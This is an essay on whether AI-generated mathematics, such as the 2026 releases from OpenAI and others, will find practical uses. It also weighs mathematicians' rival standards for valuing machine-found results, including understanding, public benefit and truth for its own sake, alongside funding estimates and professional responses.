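When OpenAI wrote in September that new mathematics might have many applications, it was extending the argument from later usefulness to results that no person had proved. Set out in full, the extended argument has three premises:

1. Abstract results have found practical uses that nobody foresaw.
2. Those uses did not depend on who had proved the results, or on whether anyone enjoyed proving them.
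3. AI-generated results resemble the earlier ones in the respects that mattered.

The argument from later usefulness, extended to AI-generated mathematics, implies that some of these results will also find practical uses that nobody foresaw. AI has already produced useful mathematics, but the clearest cases don't confirm this, because their uses were foreseen. Google used AlphaEvolve because it wanted better scheduling, and a weakness in an encryption method has an obvious use. The extended argument concerns results with no intended or obvious use, like most of the 372 that OpenAI published in October.

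The history supports the first premise only as a claim about some results. Patents directly cite a few per cent of scientific papers, and probably a smaller share of mathematics papers. In *Lessons from Chess*, Leykekhman (2026) calls the common belief that a useful 1% of pure mathematics would pay for all the rest "unsupported". The argument can therefore show at most that some AI-generated theorems will be useful, which doesn't help a funder decide how many are worth paying for.

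On the second premise, there is good evidence that a result's usefulness doesn't depend on who proved it. Cocks found the RSA system at a spy agency and Rivest's group found it at a university, and it works the same way. Cormack wanted to plan radiotherapy and Radon had no medical aim, but they solved the same problem. RSA decryption relies on Euler's theorem, and it would work just as well if a program had proved the theorem.

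Enjoyment is a harder case because, although it doesn't make a theorem truer, it kept people studying and teaching mathematics that had no immediate use. This is how Grossmann could tell Einstein about Riemann and Born could recognise Heisenberg's arrays. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) also argues that pure mathematics is useful because people pursue it without regard to use, and that a community told to chase useful problems would produce shallower work. On this view, enjoyment affected which questions people asked and who remembered the answers. AI-generated results could differ from earlier ones in both ways, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

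### Statements without concepts

Most AI proofs in 2026 settled statements that somebody had already written down. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, divides research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The AI systems Liu describes cover only problem solving and verification. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, uses the term "checklist model" for the view that mathematics advances by settling the major problems on a list. None of the five historical cases began with somebody settling a famous conjecture, and in most of them the later users took a concept from pure mathematics.

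Suppose that the users in those cases had received a correct statement and nothing else, with no proof and no surrounding theory.

| Case | What the bare statement would have given the user | Does the case survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem → RSA encryption | Everything needed, since decryption relies only on the theorem being true | Yes |
| Radon's formula → CT scanning | A formula to apply, after changes to cope with noisy measurements | Yes, though the inventors of CT never used it |
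| Boole's algebra → switching circuits | Rules for simplifying expressions, once somebody had seen that switches obey them | Partly |
| Galois's finite fields → Reed-Solomon codes | The knowledge that a field with 256 elements exists, but no way to calculate in it | Only with the construction |
| Riemann's geometry → general relativity | Very little, because Einstein needed definitions that he could alter and combine | No |

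The theorem that a finite field with 256 elements exists doesn't give the rules for multiplying those elements, which an engineer needs to build a code. A computer could find the rules by trying each of the 256 polynomials of degree 8 whose coefficients are 0 or 1, since 30 of them work as x³ + x + 1 does for eight elements. But knowing to search among polynomials already requires Galois's idea.

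RSA is the only case that both passes the test and drew on the earlier result. If this is typical, AI systems have so far mostly produced the kind of mathematics that people have least often put to practical use.

Some AI results are objects instead of statements, and people can use an object without any theory. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places:

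```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

Rows that differ so much are easy to tell apart even after interference, and NASA's Mariner 9 probe used a 32-row grid to send pictures from Mars in 1971. Shurui Liu reports that Alpöge and two collaborators used Claude in August 2026 to find grids of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known, the smallest with 668 rows. An engineer could use the 668-row grid now but has little reason to, because a 672-row grid was already available.

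One could reply that AI may build theories too, and that the results from 2026 reflect what the companies measured more than what their systems can do. In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that solving an open problem is the easiest way to show that work is both new and interesting. The tests show the same preference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs a benchmark of open problems, and its *About FrontierMath* says the benchmark admits only problems whose solutions a computer can check. There is no equivalent test for a new definition, because Lean accepts pointless definitions as readily as good ones.

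There is also evidence that AI proofs contain ideas other people can use. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with a construction from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work had inspired further results in both subjects. That month, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by counterexamples. The unit distance result was one of these, so a counterexample can also provide a method that other mathematicians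 can use.

The October release contains longer chains of AI results that build on one another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in fractions. (For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5.) Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result with a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need the formula and depends on two other new papers from the same release.

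The new error-correcting code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes closest to a new concept. But Moshkovitz told Aaronson that she still suspects a proof with a more natural code may exist. If she is right, the code's strangeness is a feature of this proof rather than of the subject, and the concept may not last. She also noticed that OpenAI's model had proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture.

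Leykekhman thinks people are still better at developing theories, but that this advantage may not last much longer. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe great hope that AI will discover new concepts by itself, though it has no record of doing so yet. The objection therefore holds against most of the 2026 results but is much weaker against later ones. A sign that it no longer holds would be other people adopting definitions that an AI system introduced.

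### Who chose the questions

Perhaps some mathematics later found uses because of how mathematicians chose what to prove. Hardy wanted theorems with generality and depth, which also make a result likely to apply elsewhere. Yin and colleagues found that the papers researchers cite most are about ten times as likely as others to appear in patents, so expert judgement does correlate with use.

Taste may also carry information about the world. Enayat describes how mathematics has moved between problems from outside and questions mathematicians posed themselves. Probability, for example, moved from gambling into pure mathematics and physics. Someone trained in a subject with that history has absorbed some of the influence of practical problems, perhaps without knowing it.

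The problems that the 2026 systems worked on arguably reflected human taste, because people posed most of them. Working mathematicians proposed the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, and an editorial board rejected any that fell below "moderately interesting". OpenAI took its August problems from areas where specialists had made no progress on the main question for at least a decade. As far as the choice of question goes, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the same claim to later usefulness whether Alpöge used Claude or worked by hand.

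But a person can pose a problem without thinking it important. Erdős posed hundreds, and Epoch AI notes that many never attracted much attention. When Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick the unsolved ones that were significant and difficult, he chose 68, about a tenth of the total. AI is also starting to choose some of the problems. OpenAI's October papers claim 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues point out that AI systems drew up that ranking.

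The supply of good problems could also run down. OpenAI began training its internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Mathematicians can pose new ones, but without a long history of failed attempts, it is harder to tell which of them need a new idea. A problem that had defeated people for 50 years probably needed one, and Barak notes that with luck the solution to a well-chosen problem is a general insight that people can use broadly.

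Nobody knows whether taste was essential. Perhaps numbers, shapes and symmetry turn up everywhere, and anything that studied them long enough would arrive at finite fields. To investigate this, Leykekhman suggests giving an AI system Euclid's postulates and no human proofs, and seeing whether it develops familiar mathematics or something alien. The program AlphaZero similarly learned chess from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any person.

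If the system rediscovered the concepts that engineers use, human taste would look less special. But AlphaZero was trained on whether it won its games, and mathematics has no equivalent of winning. The researchers would have to reward the system for some quality in its theorems, such as being short or leading to many others, and choosing that quality would reintroduce some human taste.

### Noticing that a theorem fits a need

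A theorem has no use outside mathematics until somebody connects it to a problem. Grossmann did this for Einstein, and Shannon could do it himself because he had studied both logic and electrical engineering. Cormack looked for a mathematical method in 1956 and missed Radon's paper, which had been in print for 39 years. OpenAI published 722 papers in one day, and no engineer will read them on the chance that one will help.

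Park thinks people will always be needed to notice which field of mathematics is the "true native language" of a new science. Language models are good at searching inside a settled formal system, Park argues, but only a human mind steeped in mathematics can recognize the right field. Park's main example is neural networks, inside which researchers have found many fragments of structure but no theory.

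The evidence from within mathematics points the other way. Schneier described many AI results as known techniques applied to problems where experts had not thought of using them, which involves noticing that a technique fits. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, attributes much of AI's success to the fact that it has taken in all past work in the subject, which no person can do. The unit distance disproof connected a question about dots on a plane to a distant part of number theory. This evidence doesn't show whether AI systems are as good at connecting mathematics to engineering, which they have had less chance to do.

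A large formal library would make the search easier. An AI system would have to write the practical need as a formal statement, look for a theorem whose conclusion matches, and check that the theorem's conditions hold. Cormack needed to find a function f at each point from its total along every line, which would have been easy to state formally. In a library that contained Radon's formula, the search would have found an almost word-for-word match. But the formula assumes exact totals along infinitely many lines, and a scanner has a limited number of noisy ones. Lean could confirm that the formula is correct, but that wouldn't show whether this difference matters, and Cormack's first exact solution failed because of it.

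A machine would also be well suited to making discoveries like Shannon's. Mathlib states many theorems for any Boolean algebra, which is any system that satisfies a short list of rules. Once someone proves in Lean that switching circuits satisfy those rules, all of these theorems apply to circuits with no further work. An AI system could attempt the same proof for thousands of other systems, because Lean can check each attempt. Someone would still have to describe the relays in a suitable form, as Shannon did.

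Einstein's need is the hard case because a search, like Rav's oracle, can only address a need that a person or AI system has stated.

Mathematics could be useful even if no human understood it. Suppose people had never been able to grasp calculus, but AI systems had a formal library of it and used it to design machines. An engineer asks how much fuel a 1-tonne rocket needs to gain 9 km a second if its exhaust leaves at 3 km a second. The system solves an equation about rates of change and calculates that the rocket must start with e³, or about 20.1, times its final mass. The engineer, who has never heard of e, loads 19.1 tonnes of fuel, and the rocket reaches the right speed.

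The mathematics is plainly useful here, though nobody understands it. Using a theorem in practice requires judging when it applies, and in this story the AI system does that. If the system had ignored gravity and air drag, a rocket launched from the ground would have fallen short even with a flawless proof. Park argues that after a failure people ask what the model left out, since the certificate was valid, and that someone has to be able to answer.

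The engineer has some protection, though, from being able to check the answer with arithmetic. By conservation of momentum, a rocket that throws out 1% of its remaining mass at 3 km a second gains 30 metres a second. After 300 such throws it has gained 9 km a second and has 0.99^300 of its mass left, or about 4.9%, so it must have started with 20.4 times its final mass. Throws of 0.1% give 20.12, which is even closer to the AI system's figure. An engineer who kept trying smaller throws would be well on the way to inventing calculus, so it is hard to imagine people using such a theory for long without some of them starting to understand it. More advanced mathematics may have no easy check of this kind, and then people would have to build the machine to find out whether it works.

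People in this world could no longer ask new questions in the language of calculus. Maxwell's equations and Einstein's are statements about rates of change, so AI systems would have to find laws like these as well as apply them. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) worries about a version of this happening now. If people in science and industry stop relying on mathematics to understand what they are doing, they will turn to AI for guidance, and mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy. Avigad doesn't expect concepts themselves to disappear, because machines need them too. A language model would be very inefficient if it multiplied large numbers by describing every carried digit in words.

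Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would turn out to be useful if mathematicians understood the ideas in all of them. The alternative, he wrote, is to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. The thought experiment suggests that this could work. The argument from later usefulness would then still be a reason to produce the mathematics, but no longer a reason to employ mathematicians.

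### How long a test would take

Barak cites Hardy's failed prediction about number theory and relativity as evidence that nobody can tell which research will have uses. He therefore thinks it would be unwise to replace people with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon. Even if these communities produced equally valuable work, nobody could verify that in the near future, because the uses of basic science are so unpredictable and slow to arrive.

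A rough calculation supports him. If each result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever leading to a practical use, the 372 results from October would lead to 0.37 uses on average, with a 69% chance of no uses at all. A century without a use would therefore be weak evidence that the release was worse than human work. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000 would take roughly 16,000 results, which should lead to about 16 uses at the higher rate and 8 at the lower. Nobody has measured the rate for human mathematics, so there is no agreed figure to compare with.

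This would apply equally to a new school of human mathematicians, so it doesn't count against the usefulness of AI-generated mathematics. But it is a reason not to act as though the comparison had already been settled in AI's favour. Some universities are making cuts that would be slow to reverse. Park estimates that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, and notes that West Virginia University voted in 2023 to end its graduate programmes in mathematics to close a budget deficit. Dartmouth is not accepting applications to its mathematics graduate programme for 2027–28, which Leykekhman cites as a sign of institutional uncertainty.

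AI results could be put to use sooner than earlier mathematics was. Some of the past delay occurred because nobody noticed that a theorem met a need, and AI search could reduce that part. It could not have shortened the years before electronics were fast enough to use Reed-Solomon codes. If uses of the October results start to appear within five or ten years, Barak's objection will be much weaker.

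Barak is more hopeful that people can keep up with what AI produces. People's brains have hardly changed since prehistory, yet universities routinely teach undergraduates relativity and quantum mechanics, which are the product of centuries of work. He credits abstraction, which packs a long argument into an idea people can use as a single step, and he expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. People might not follow every step of a proof, much as nobody now checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

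Abstraction can probably keep many AI results understandable to people if someone does the work, though nobody can promise this for every result. Moshkovitz's experience with the Unique Games paper gives the idea some support. She asked the model Astra what one of the proof's main components achieves, and it put the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. But the undergraduate courses Barak admires took generations of teachers to write, and nobody has yet managed to compress the proofs of some results, such as the four-colour theorem.

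### The estimate with cheaper results

In the earlier estimate, a result had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion benefit after 75 years. At a 3% discount rate, that chance is worth about $1.09 million today, so a human result that costs $100,000 would return about $11 per dollar. Only two inputs need to change for AI-generated results.

The cost is far lower. Counting failed attempts, the October results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 each. The computing for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August cost about $2,000 in total, according to the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. That figure covers finding the solutions but not the human work on the manuscripts. The table uses round figures of $1,000 and $10,000.

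A user is probably also less likely to notice the result, because nobody has lectured on it, put it in a textbook or taught it to a future engineer. The table compares this likelihood with that for a result people proved and understood.

| Chance of being noticed, compared with a human result | Value today | Return per dollar at $10,000 a result | Return per dollar at $1,000 a result |
|---|---|---|---|
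| The same | $1.09 million | $109 | $1,090 |
| One tenth | $109,000 | $10.90 | $109 |
| One hundredth | $10,900 | $1.09 | $10.90 |
| One thousandth | $1,090 | $0.11 | $1.09 |

An AI result that costs a tenth as much as a human one gives the same return per dollar if it is a tenth as likely to reach a user. The lower cost can therefore make up for a good deal of neglect, but not for being ignored completely. It also means that a funder may gain more by paying to have results explained than by paying for new ones. Suppose $10,000 pays for about a month of a mathematician's time, and the resulting explanation raises a result's chance of being noticed from one in a hundred to one in ten. The total cost doubles to $20,000, and the return rises from $1.09 to $5.45 per dollar. Park proposes "comprehension residencies" for this purpose, in which mathematicians would reconstruct and simplify machine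 proofs and deliver an explanation instead of a new theorem.

Cheap proofs also undermine the case for proving theorems before anyone needs them. The $1.09 million estimate depends on the user being stuck without the earlier result. If a model can prove a theorem within a month of somebody needing it, having the proof already saves only that month, which is worth about $2,700 even if the result is as easy to notice as a human one. That would not cover a cost of $10,000, so a sensible funder would wait until someone needs the theorem before having the model prove it.

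That strategy works only for some questions. OpenAI's model failed on 91% of the problems it attempted in October, so users could not count on getting an answer when they needed it. The strategy also requires a user who can state what to prove, so theories like the geometry that Einstein needed are still worth having in advance.

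## Usefulness, understanding and other standards for worthwhile results

Return per dollar measures only practical use. Many mathematicians think a result can be worth having for other reasons, and in 2026 they have argued about which reasons should count now that AI supplies proofs cheaply. Four results help to compare their answers:

- A calculation that is useful but that nobody understands. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, imagines spending $10 billion of computing on the equations for containing plasma, the hot gas in a fusion reactor. Engineers could design power stations sooner, even if nobody could explain the solution for another century or two.
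- The Jacobian counterexample, which people understand but which has no known practical use.
- AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google's engineers both use and understand.
- The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which so far has no practical use and which nobody can explain from end to end.

### Doing mathematics and explaining it

Some mathematicians think human understanding is the only thing that makes a theorem worth proving. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, concludes from this that mathematicians should refuse to use AI in their work.

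The essay begins with an experiment from July 2026. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper on matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus, which had no access to the paper. Danus produced an equivalent proof. Weinreich argues that, until then, a paper had certified that its author had worked through a piece of mathematics and completely understood it, and that it no longer does so if a machine can write it.

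This matters so much to Weinreich because mathematicians seem to value solving problems more than having the solutions. They invite each other to speak about their latest results, whether or not those results are important. They prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because it is hard and leads to further research. Weinreich compares them to athletes, whose job is more to play their sport well than to win.

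Tao has suggested that people could earn credit by digesting machine proofs, but Weinreich doubts that reading can replace writing, which is how mathematicians come to understand an argument. Tao disclosed using AI-generated ideas in his own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. Weinreich likens this to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of either a win and a loss or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

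The chess comparison leaves out the reader. Someone who relays an explanation hasn't shown any skill, but a reader who follows the cubic equation behind the counterexample understands the counterexample, whoever thought of the equation. The evidence about mathematicians' habits shows what they enjoy and admire, which doesn't settle what anybody else should pay for.

Writing probably does matter as much as Weinreich believes, but a person can write up a proof that a machine found. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) agree that writing partly creates understanding, but find that a paper's origin is a poor guide to how much understanding went into it. One mathematician may write a paper by carefully manipulating symbols with little thought about their meaning, while another may study an AI-generated result for months and explain it thoroughly.

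One of Weinreich's own proposals fits this better than a ban does. Journals would replace authorship with co-ownership, which any mathematician could claim, even after publication, by showing that they understand the work as well as an author should. Some papers might have hundreds of co-owners. The process would be slow, because explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take a whole graduate course. It would work equally well for a theorem that AI had proved.

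Weinreich has other objections to AI, including the danger of systems escaping their developers' control. Those are reasons to avoid the companies' products for any purpose, and they don't help anyone decide whether a particular theorem is worthwhile.

Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, expects mathematicians to use AI as routinely as they use typesetting software, but he criticizes what the profession rewards. He made his name by proving a well-known conjecture about certain symmetry groups, but he thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions was the main ingredient of the proof. He says that by the profession's unwritten rules, "definitions are worth zero points".

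Bessis thinks this reward system used to work reasonably well. Other people could check a proof, which protected mathematicians from favouritism, and hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without inventing new concepts, so credit for the theorem also rewarded the concepts. He thinks the mistake was telling the public and students that theorems were the point, which became clear when AI proved theorems without supplying the concepts.

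His example of the damage is from sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work that included proving how to pack equal spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. Volunteers spent years preparing a Lean version of her work. The company Math Inc built on their efforts and announced a complete version first, with about 200,000 lines of code. The code lacked the general, reusable definitions that Mathlib needs. Somebody could still rewrite it in that form, but for little reward, because Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first. Thurston's account of foliations describes much the same thing happening without machines.

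Bessis acknowledges that rewarding clarity would give committees more room to favour their friends, because the clarity of an explanation, unlike the correctness of a proof, is partly a matter of opinion. He replies that choosing which problems count was always subjective. Committees could also look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether other people have adopted a definition or taught from an explanation. *Math after AI* suggests that the change need not be drastic, because the "inefficiency" of academic evaluation has always let some people build careers on other contributions.

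Bessis goes too far when he says that a correct but unintelligible proof adds nothing to mathematics. Volunteers who did not understand the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis used it to prove Robin's inequality within two days.

Understanding is hard to defend as the only standard, because it would rank the Jacobian counterexample above the fusion calculation, which could make electricity cheaper. Bessis doesn't defend that ranking. He calls spending $10 billion on the fusion calculation a rational investment, and says he would not spend it on the Riemann hypothesis.

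### Public benefit

In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues from the public benefit of research. He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but decline because they value the slow process of running experiments, a choice nobody would accept. He asks mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems why the public should support work on those problems if solving them has no public value. If solving them does have value, he argues, keeping AI out works against the public good.

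Juhász also compares such mathematicians to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the scenery. He notes that researchers have applied topology and differential equations to detecting and treating cancer, and that more abstract work may find uses later, though he doesn't claim that theorems are cures.

Delaying an abstract theorem usually does less harm than delaying a cure, because the public gains little from having a result sooner unless somebody is waiting for it. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a cure by even a year would be a disaster. Reed and Solomon needed finite fields in 1960. If Galois had published in 1880 instead of 1830, they would still have had the theory 80 years before they needed it.

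A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, much as a programmer can rely on Euler's theorem without knowing the proof. But Einstein had to understand the mathematics he used. Juhász partly allows for this by assuming that AI will produce proofs people can read and study. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet meet that condition.

There is also a way out of the dilemma, because a problem may benefit the public through the people who work on it, even if its answer is never used. Born and Shannon learned matrices and Boole's algebra from people who knew them well enough to teach them. This kind of benefit meets Juhász's own standard and is a reason to pay people to work on problems that AI could solve, much as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. It isn't a reason to stop others from giving the same problems to AI, so his case against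 a ban still holds.

The coachman comparison works for the RSA programmer, who needs only the result, as a passenger due in the next town by noon needs only to get there. But a student learning number theory is more like someone who wants to go for a walk, and so has no use for a car.

If mathematics is instead closer to an art, Juhász replies, it should enrich society as a whole, and he doesn't see why the public would prefer a purely human solution. He thinks human proofs could keep a value of their own, as handcrafted goods have. That market would probably be small, because few people outside mathematics can appreciate a proof the way they can a handmade chair.

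By the standard of public benefit, the fusion calculation comes first and the scheduling rule second. The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof might only be useful later. By the estimates for AI-generated results, that chance is worth from about $1,000 to $1 million for each result, depending on whether users notice it. Most mathematicians would find it absurd to rank a scheduling rule above a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If they are right, public benefit in this narrow sense can't be the only standard.

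### Truth for its own sake

The Riemann hypothesis was settled after 167 years as an open question. Many people feel that settling it was worth something, whether or not anybody ever uses the theorem or follows the proof.

*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students, points out that if truth is the only goal, society should divide its spending on mathematics according to how much truth each recipient can produce, whether that is "a computational model, a human, a plank of wood". The guide instead treats mathematics as a human practice, like dancing or cooking, that people began without first deciding it was worthwhile.

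Someone who cares only about truth could accept this and fund the machines. A deeper problem with that view is that truths are easy to produce. If every truth had some worth of its own, a computer adding numbers all night could produce results worth more in total than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

*Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (2026), an essay by the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, takes its title from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that holds every possible book. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes Litt's version, in which superintelligent AI systems have filled the shelves with every possible proof and a human mathematician can wander about and read any volume.

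In one sense people already have this library, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program could generate every string in order of length and keep the ones that Lean accepts. It would eventually find every theorem that Lean's rules can prove. But the search would take far too long, since 50 different symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long. Most of the theorems it found would also be as dull as 17 + 18 = 35. Like Rav's oracle, the library would be useful only to people who knew what to ask.

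So the worth of a truth depends on somebody's interest in it. Suppose a computer had checked the Riemann proof with nobody watching, and its disk had then been wiped. The hypothesis would be as true as it is today, but nobody would be better off. In November, people learned that it is true, and Hadari and Koberda treat explaining the argument as a separate task still to be done.

The gain from a proof goes mainly to people who wanted to know whether the result was true and to mathematicians whose own theorems had assumed it. Both groups are large for the Riemann hypothesis. David Hilbert, who put it on his list of problems in 1900, is said to have remarked that if he woke after a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved it. Both groups may be tiny for many of the results that OpenAI published in October, and they may be empty for a theorem that only an AI system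 has ever stated.

On this account, a person can benefit from an answer without following the proof, but only if they understand the question. A teenager who knows what primes are can enjoy learning whether the twin prime conjecture is true, but very few people could enjoy learning that a statement resting on 5,600 lines of definitions is true.

A standard based on truth alone also rates all correct proofs of a theorem as equally good. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions for AI systems. Litt estimated that the systems had together solved six to eight. In passages that Bessis quotes, Litt adds that many of the correct solutions were badly written and that their main ideas were often unclear. The human solutions tended to introduce useful new objects and terms. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, but the comparison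 still shows that correct solutions can differ in quality.

### Standards that depend on the purpose

Avigad thinks the debate concentrates too much on proving theorems. In Avigad's view, AI for mathematics also includes well-organised formal libraries, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and neural networks that find patterns in data or approximate solutions to equations. Companies have spent far more on getting language models to prove theorems, which Avigad says is "sucking the air out of the room".

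These other tools need other standards. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations began with an approximate solution that a computer built. An approximate solution is not a theorem and may explain nothing by itself, but this one was worth having because they learned from it what to prove.

Avigad also gives a reason not to treat today's standards as permanent. In a 1964 letter, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared Serge Lang's abstract style of number theory to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden, and feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics before the end of the century. Instead, abstract methods of that kind helped Wiles prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Siegel's mistake shows that distaste is poor evidence against a new method. The comparison with AI-generated mathematics is only partial, though, because the mathematicians whose style Siegel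 disliked understood their own work.

Bessis suggests treating pure and applied mathematics as different compromises between being intelligible and being applicable. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes a different division, in which publications exist to help people understand mathematics and a "Mathematical Universal Machine" measures its progress. Such a machine would need a way to weigh theorems against one another. Their truth alone doesn't determine those weights, so somebody would have to build in human judgements of importance.

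If the standard depends on purpose, different results have to meet different requirements. Engineers who want to rely on the fusion calculation need experiments that confirm its predictions and some way to tell when the equations stop applying. Someone citing the Riemann hypothesis needs a formal proof and a statement that experts have checked, while someone extending the proof needs an explanation of it.

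| Result | Human understanding | Public benefit | Truth for its own sake | Standard that depends on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion calculation that nobody can follow | Not worthwhile until somebody explains it | Very worthwhile | Worthwhile only if it proves something people wanted to know | Worthwhile as engineering, if experiments confirm it |
| Jacobian counterexample | Worthwhile | A small chance of later use | Worthwhile, since it settled a question from 1939 | Worthwhile as mathematics |
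| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Worthwhile, though the idea is small | Worthwhile | Nothing to value, since nobody proved that the rule is the best | Worthwhile as engineering |
| Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Not worthwhile until people can explain it | A small chance of later use | Among the most valuable results ever | Worthwhile for anyone who needs the answer, but unfinished for anyone who needs the ideas |

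The mixed standard, which accepts either usefulness or understanding, leads to the most sensible judgments but is also the easiest to abuse. Promoters can defend a useless result as a contribution to understanding, or one that nobody understands as something that may be useful one day. The remedy is to ask people to state a result's purpose when they release it, and then to judge the result by that purpose.

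### Funding, publication, credit and training

The choice of standard would change how the profession works. The table sets out what each one would mean if people applied it consistently.

| Standard | Funding | Publication | Credit | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | Pay people to work on mathematics and explain it | Accept a paper only if somebody can explain it | Goes to people who show that they understand | Students solve problems and write proofs themselves |
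| Public benefit | Pay for whatever gives the most use per dollar, which may be computing | Release results quickly, in a form that engineers can search | Goes to whoever makes a result usable | Students learn to work with scientists and engineers |
| Truth for its own sake | Pay the cheapest reliable source of answers | Require a formal proof and a carefully checked statement | Goes to whoever settles the question first | A few people learn to pose questions and check statements |
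| Standard that depends on purpose | Separate budgets for finding results and for explaining them | Separate venues for verified results and for explanations | Separate credit for finding, checking and explaining | Students learn traditional mathematics and the new tools |

Journals may be moving away from the position Weinreich favors. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, reported in September an emerging consensus that journals should mainly judge the quality of the mathematics itself. That policy would treat a human paper and an identical AI-generated one alike. It is fair to readers, who get the same theorem and explanation either way, but less helpful to a hiring committee, which wants to know what the applicant can do.

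Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to give more weight in promotions to papers written without it. Departments would find this hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell whether a paper's author used AI. An oral examination would be a better test, since it would show what applicants understand, however they learned it.

Avigad has nearly the opposite complaint about hiring. Young mathematicians who learned to build formal libraries or train neural networks often had to publish in computer science, and those publications "count for nothing on job applications" in mathematics. Many of them left for technology companies. Avigad would like all doctoral students to learn the basics of these tools, just as they now learn some algebra and topology that they may never use in their research.

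Hadari and Koberda argue that, for the sake of future generations, society should keep training people to do research even if AI systems become permanently better at it than any person. Living well includes taking part in intellectual life, they say, and people learn to do this through something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to pass on to the next. If one generation stopped, nobody could assume that AI systems would later restore what it had lost.

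This argument is an incomplete case for mathematics, because it applies equally to history or music and leaves open how many mathematicians a country needs. Hadari and Koberda argue more specifically that, although everyone relies on experts and instruments, people who rely on a system they can't question, replace or govern have lost some control over their own thinking, even if the system is never wrong. Their argument supports keeping enough mathematicians to question what AI systems produce, especially in fields such as cryptography, where governments and companies act on the results.

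### What mathematicians have asked for

The first large collective statement was the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026. It grew out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, it had 16 authors and more than 130 signatories when it appeared. A later copy of the list, *Signatories*, has 4,443 names. The International Mathematical Union also endorsed the declaration. Silicon Reckoner, a blog that followed the drafting, reports that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied".

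Perhaps for that reason, the declaration includes several standards. Its signatories value proofs because they give certainty and explain why a conclusion is true. They accept both curiosity and practical problems as reasons for research. They want mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for the correctness of their work.

They also hold that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly meets this standard, because anyone with a large enough computer can check the published code. But the standard will be hard to maintain if readers come to need a company's best model to explain such proofs, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games paper.

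The mood was angrier after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Three days later, a group of Fields Medallists published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, about the gap between AI companies and the mathematical community. Weinreich reports that 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September. More than 100 mathematicians had launched the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September to protect human mathematicians from AI, and by late September it had about 700 members. Signing a statement takes less commitment than joining an organisation, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many people who object to how the companies behave don't want to give up AI altogether.

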